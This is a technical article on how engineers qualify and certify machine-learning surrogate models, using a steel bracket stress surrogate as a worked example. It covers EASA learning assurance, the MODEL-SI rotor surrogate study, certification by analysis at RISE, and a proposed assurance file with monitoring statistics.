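V&V 40 was written for physics-based models of medical devices, but in January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the same two judgements for AI models that supply evidence about drugs. In aviation, the *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) use a related method, setting requirements for helicopter simulations according to influence, predictability and credibility. Applying the rule to a bracket surrogate is therefore a modest extension.

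| Stage | The surrogate's influence | Consequence of an error | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early screening | Medium, because it picks the finalists | Low, because the solver checks them | Test on shapes held back from training |
| Release to production | High if nobody runs the solver, low otherwise | High, because an error may mean new tooling | Very large qualification test, or a solver run |
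| Proof of compliance | Should be low | Very high, because people may be injured | Validated solver and physical tests |

At the screening stage, testing the surrogate on whole shapes that were not in its training data is enough to show whether its ranking is useful.

The release needs stronger evidence if the surrogate decides alone. Under the earlier cost rule, a solver check is justified when the chance of an error that would be found only after tooling exceeds 0.04%. To show with 95% confidence that the surrogate's average error rate is below that, the engineer needs about 7,500 test cases without an unacceptable error, which would cost 1.5 million euros. A solver run on the chosen bracket costs 200 euros and greatly reduces the surrogate's influence on the decision. A firm can thus satisfy the rule by collecting more evidence or by relying less on the surrogate. The second option is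 far cheaper unless the firm releases thousands of different brackets.

When the firm has to prove compliance, the surrogate should hardly count as evidence. Where an error would be discovered only in the field, the clean test would need ten times as many cases. Under certification guidance quoted in *Additional information and links*, a handout from the conference where Garcia spoke, engineers should consider how accurate or conservative an analysis is and compare the structure with ones already tested. For the bracket, this means a load test on a difficult shape and a solver model that matches the result. Engineers can still use the surrogate to help choose which shape and load to test, but they should add some of their own choosing, since the surrogate may be wrong about which cases are most dangerous.

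### Learning assurance, step by step

For a network inside a product, EASA asks for *learning assurance*. This is planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the network performs as required on new and slightly disturbed inputs.

Conventional software assurance cannot supply this confidence. Testers normally check that their tests exercise every part of the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a network uses all its neurons to some degree on every input, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage and show almost nothing. Engineers also cannot trace an individual weight back to a requirement.

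EASA therefore adds steps for data and training to the usual development process. With the bracket surrogate as an exercise, they run as follows:

1. The engineers state what the whole system must do and how much harm a wrong output could cause.
2. They derive requirements for the network and for the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. These include the conditions in which it will operate, much like a domain of validity. One requirement for the bracket might be that predictions are no more than 30 MPa too low.
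3. They collect the data, check that they are correct, complete and representative, and divide them into sets for training, tuning and testing.
4. They choose the type of network and the measures of error, train it, and record the settings and software so that others can trace how each version came about.
5. They test the trained network on independent data and check that small changes in the inputs do not upset it. EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new cases. A clean test on 299 brackets drawn from actual use would contribute to this.
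6. They convert the network into the form in which it will run, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
7. They test the converted network on the computer and in the system where it will work.
8. They compare the results with the original requirements, and someone independent reviews the data and the training.

The W-shaped process takes its name from its diagram, in which the work descends from requirements to training, rises through tests of the trained network, descends again to implementation and rises through tests of the finished system. The diagram for ordinary aviation development is V-shaped.

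The conversion in step 6 also matters in a design office. A plug-in that reads the bracket's dimensions from a drawing could mistake a diameter for a radius, and no test of the network alone would detect the error.

The FAA has reservations about a standard that emphasises the development process over the resulting network. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error, the sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the permitted inputs, and then show that the deployed system meets them. This criticism is fair for a surrogate, because a team can follow all eight steps and still train on a solver that understates every peak.

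### A surrogate in a flight simulation

Both sets of rules apply when AI supplies part of a simulation that may serve as evidence. EASA commissioned researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences to study such a case for a small electric aircraft that takes off vertically. *MODEL-SI* (2024), EASA's set of slides on the study, presents the researchers' views, not official policy.

Their surrogate supplies the thrust and torque of five rotors to a conventional flight simulation. Its eight inputs are the airspeed, two airflow angles and the five rotor speeds. The researchers trained a network on about 2,000 results from a simple rotor model. They then froze some of its layers and retrained the rest on about 60 results from a more detailed program that tracks the swirling air behind the rotors.

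Even with so little detailed data, this approach had an average error of 3.1%, compared with 10.8% for a network trained only on the detailed results and 3.9% for a Gaussian process that combined both kinds of data.

But these errors are presumably measured against the detailed program, which also has errors. For one flight condition, the researchers compared it with a flow simulation that used about 180 million cells and needed far more computation. The detailed program's thrust was 9% lower for the front propellers and 10% higher for the rear ones, and its lift coefficient for the wing was 32% higher. These differences between the physics models were several times larger than the surrogate's average error. The researchers had planned to use the flow simulations as their reference, but could not run enough of them in a 20-month project.

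Other difficulties appeared once the surrogate ran inside the simulation:

- The network estimates its own uncertainty by predicting many times with slightly different weights, so its answers vary. Finding the settings for steady flight requires repeatable answers, and the researchers had to adapt their method.
- One prediction takes about 0.025 seconds. This is much slower than the simple rotor model, and in some conditions the simulation could no longer run in real time.
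- The estimated uncertainty stayed about the same where the errors were larger, which is the failure that Tangsali and colleagues found with cars.
- The test error was not always a reliable guide, and someone had to check the results by hand.

The researchers consider networks mature enough for this kind of curve fitting, but think they must become more reliable before they can be used in certification. They found learning assurance "neither easy nor cheap". They also suggest using AI to find the flight conditions where safety margins are small, so that engineers can plan flight tests there. This fits the view that engineers may use a surrogate to search for important cases, but should base their decisions on other evidence.

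### What hinders certification by analysis

In certification by analysis, simulation results replace some physical tests as proof that a product meets its requirements. Manufacturers favour it because physical tests are expensive. Santandrea and colleagues describe the position of the certification bodies. Santandrea worked for one of these bodies, the Swedish research institute RISE, when he did this research.

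A certification body usually receives a written report rather than the model itself, so it has to treat the model as a black box. Reports from different manufacturers vary in content and detail, and no certification body can employ experts in every kind of simulation. The body should also review how the manufacturer controls its models, data and staff, because good agreement with one test does not show that the manufacturer used the same model afterwards.

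Surrogates make most of this harder. An expert can rebuild a finite element model of the bracket from a good report and compare the results. This isn't possible with a trained network, so the certification body would need the network itself or a checker that works on its output.

Physical test laboratories also need accreditation, which includes regular outside audits, a safeguard that simulation lacks. NAFEMS publishes a quality standard for simulation, but Santandrea and colleagues know of no certification scheme that requires it. In a RISE study of steel beams in a fire, one group tested beams physically and another simulated them. The simulated results varied more than the test results, and in about 13% of cases they made the beam look safer than the tests did. All the simulated results complied with the rules and would have been equally acceptable for certification.

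RISE's established scheme for certifying scaffolding shows how practice differs from the documents. RISE loads a section 8 metres high until it fails. It considers the simulation model validated if the simulated failure load and deformations are within 10% of the measured ones. It then extends the model to 24 metres to determine how much load the scaffolding may carry. The rules require no mesh study, and the 10% criterion ignores uncertainty in the test and the simulation. Extending the model is defensible because the same equations govern both heights. A surrogate trained on 8-metre scaffolds would lack this justification for predicting behaviour at 24 metres.

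Road barriers have stricter rules for simulation. A new barrier has to pass real crash tests, but a manufacturer can certify a modified version by simulation alone if the change does not much affect how the barrier responds to a crash. The standard also limits the simulation's numerical errors and how far its results may differ from the original crash test. If the barrier moved 1 metre in that test, the simulated movement may differ by up to 20 centimetres. This resembles qualification within a domain of validity, with the tested barrier at its centre. The certification body still normally cannot inspect the model, and it cannot easily confirm that the reported figures came from it. RISE adds checks such as a risk assessment and a review of the mesh, but expects some manufacturers to resist requests that go beyond the standard.

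These cases concern classical simulation. The best-documented surrogates come from aircraft makers, but even among these, the fatigue-life pipeline described earlier did not meet the Airbus criterion for separating test data from training data. Published cases probably also come from the more careful firms, so they are weak evidence of practice at a supplier that bought a surrogate recently and keeps its test results in a spreadsheet.

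A regulator cannot make up for poor records. Garcia estimates that certifying a large aeroplane takes about five years and 1,500 documents, of which EASA reviews 40% to 70%. EASA relies on the manufacturer's own organisation for the rest.

### An assurance file for the bracket surrogate

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the bracket, the central claim might be that a design with a predicted stress of up to 208 MPa will stay within the 250 MPa limit. The 42 MPa margin allows 30 MPa for the surrogate's error and 12 MPa for the solver's. A test on 299 cases in which no error exceeded the surrogate's allowance supports that allowance for only 99% of predictions, so the file should state the 99% beside the claim.

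No standard prescribes a complete assurance file for a design-office surrogate. In the table, "published" marks items that follow existing standards or guidance, some of which was written for AI inside products. "Synthesis" marks items that combine evidence from earlier sections in a form that no standard prescribes. The figures are for the bracket example.

| Item | Entry for the bracket surrogate | Basis |
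|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Ranks designs and supports the choice of finalists; never the only evidence for a safety-critical release | Published: V&V 40 |
| Domain of validity | One type of steel, walls of 4 to 8 mm, corner radii of 2 to 6 mm, steady loads up to 12 kilonewtons | Published: EASA's guidance |
| Limit on unusual combinations | Mahalanobis distance of at most 3 | Synthesis |
| Data record | 500 solver runs with solver version, mesh rule, loads, author and any runs left out | Published: NASA's standard, EASA's guidance |
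| Test evidence | Peak-stress error in each of 299 independent cases, with strain gauge results for the solver | Published in principle; the number of cases is synthesis |
| Test on search results | Separate solver runs on designs that a search has picked | Synthesis |
| Fallback | Solver run by a named specialist; a failed run counts as a rejected design | Synthesis |
| Reviewer's duties | Write down an expected range first, take the load from the original specification, order a solver run when in doubt | Synthesis |
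| Version control | Frozen network, input code and software libraries under one version number | Published: EASA's guidance |
| Monitoring | Ten randomly chosen accepted predictions a month, repeated with the solver | Published in principle; the sample size is synthesis |
| Requalification | List of changes and error counts that suspend use | Partly published: EASA's guidance; the error counts are synthesis |

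The intended use deserves the most care, because people tend to extend it without noticing. They may start using a surrogate for ranking and end up using it for release decisions because its predictions have looked good for a year. The file should therefore list the decisions for which nobody may use the surrogate, and name the person who can change the list.

The data record should also cover runs left out of the training set. MODEL-SI found that removing unconverged simulations can improve a network. But if the solver fails mainly on brackets with very tight corners, removing those runs leaves a gap where the engineer most needs data.

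Ten solver runs a month cost 24,000 euros a year. Suppose the engineer suspends the surrogate after two predictions in a year that are more than 30 MPa too low. If the errors follow the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 MPa, chance alone would lead to a suspension in only about 1% of years. If the rate of such errors had risen to 3%, the engineer would suspend the surrogate within a year, after at most 120 runs, about 88% of the time.

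A shift in the average error shows up much sooner, because the average of ten errors has a standard deviation of only about 3 MPa. Suppose the engineer investigates whenever a month's predictions average more than 8 MPa too low. A surrogate that has started to predict 10 MPa too low on average would trigger an investigation in about three months out of four, while a sound one would trigger a false alarm in about one year out of fifteen. The sample has to be random, because a reviewer who picks only doubtful predictions will make the surrogate look worse than it is.

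Not every change requires the whole qualification again. EASA's guidance asks for an analysis of which evidence a change affects, and the bracket shows how much the answer can vary:

- If the firm moves the same network to a new computer, the engineer can run the 299 old inputs on both machines and compare the predictions. This needs no solver runs.
- If the firm switches to a stronger steel with the same elastic properties, the stresses in an elastic bracket stay the same. The engineer has to revise the 250 MPa limit but not the surrogate.
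- If someone changes the solver's mesh rule, the old training and test results no longer represent the reference. The engineer should rerun a sample, especially at tight corners, before deciding whether to retrain.
- If someone retrains the network, the new version needs a fresh qualification test.
- If designers want thinner walls or a different alloy, the firm needs new solver runs and probably new physical tests. Until these are finished, such brackets go to the solver, and a new alloy needs its own material data there too.
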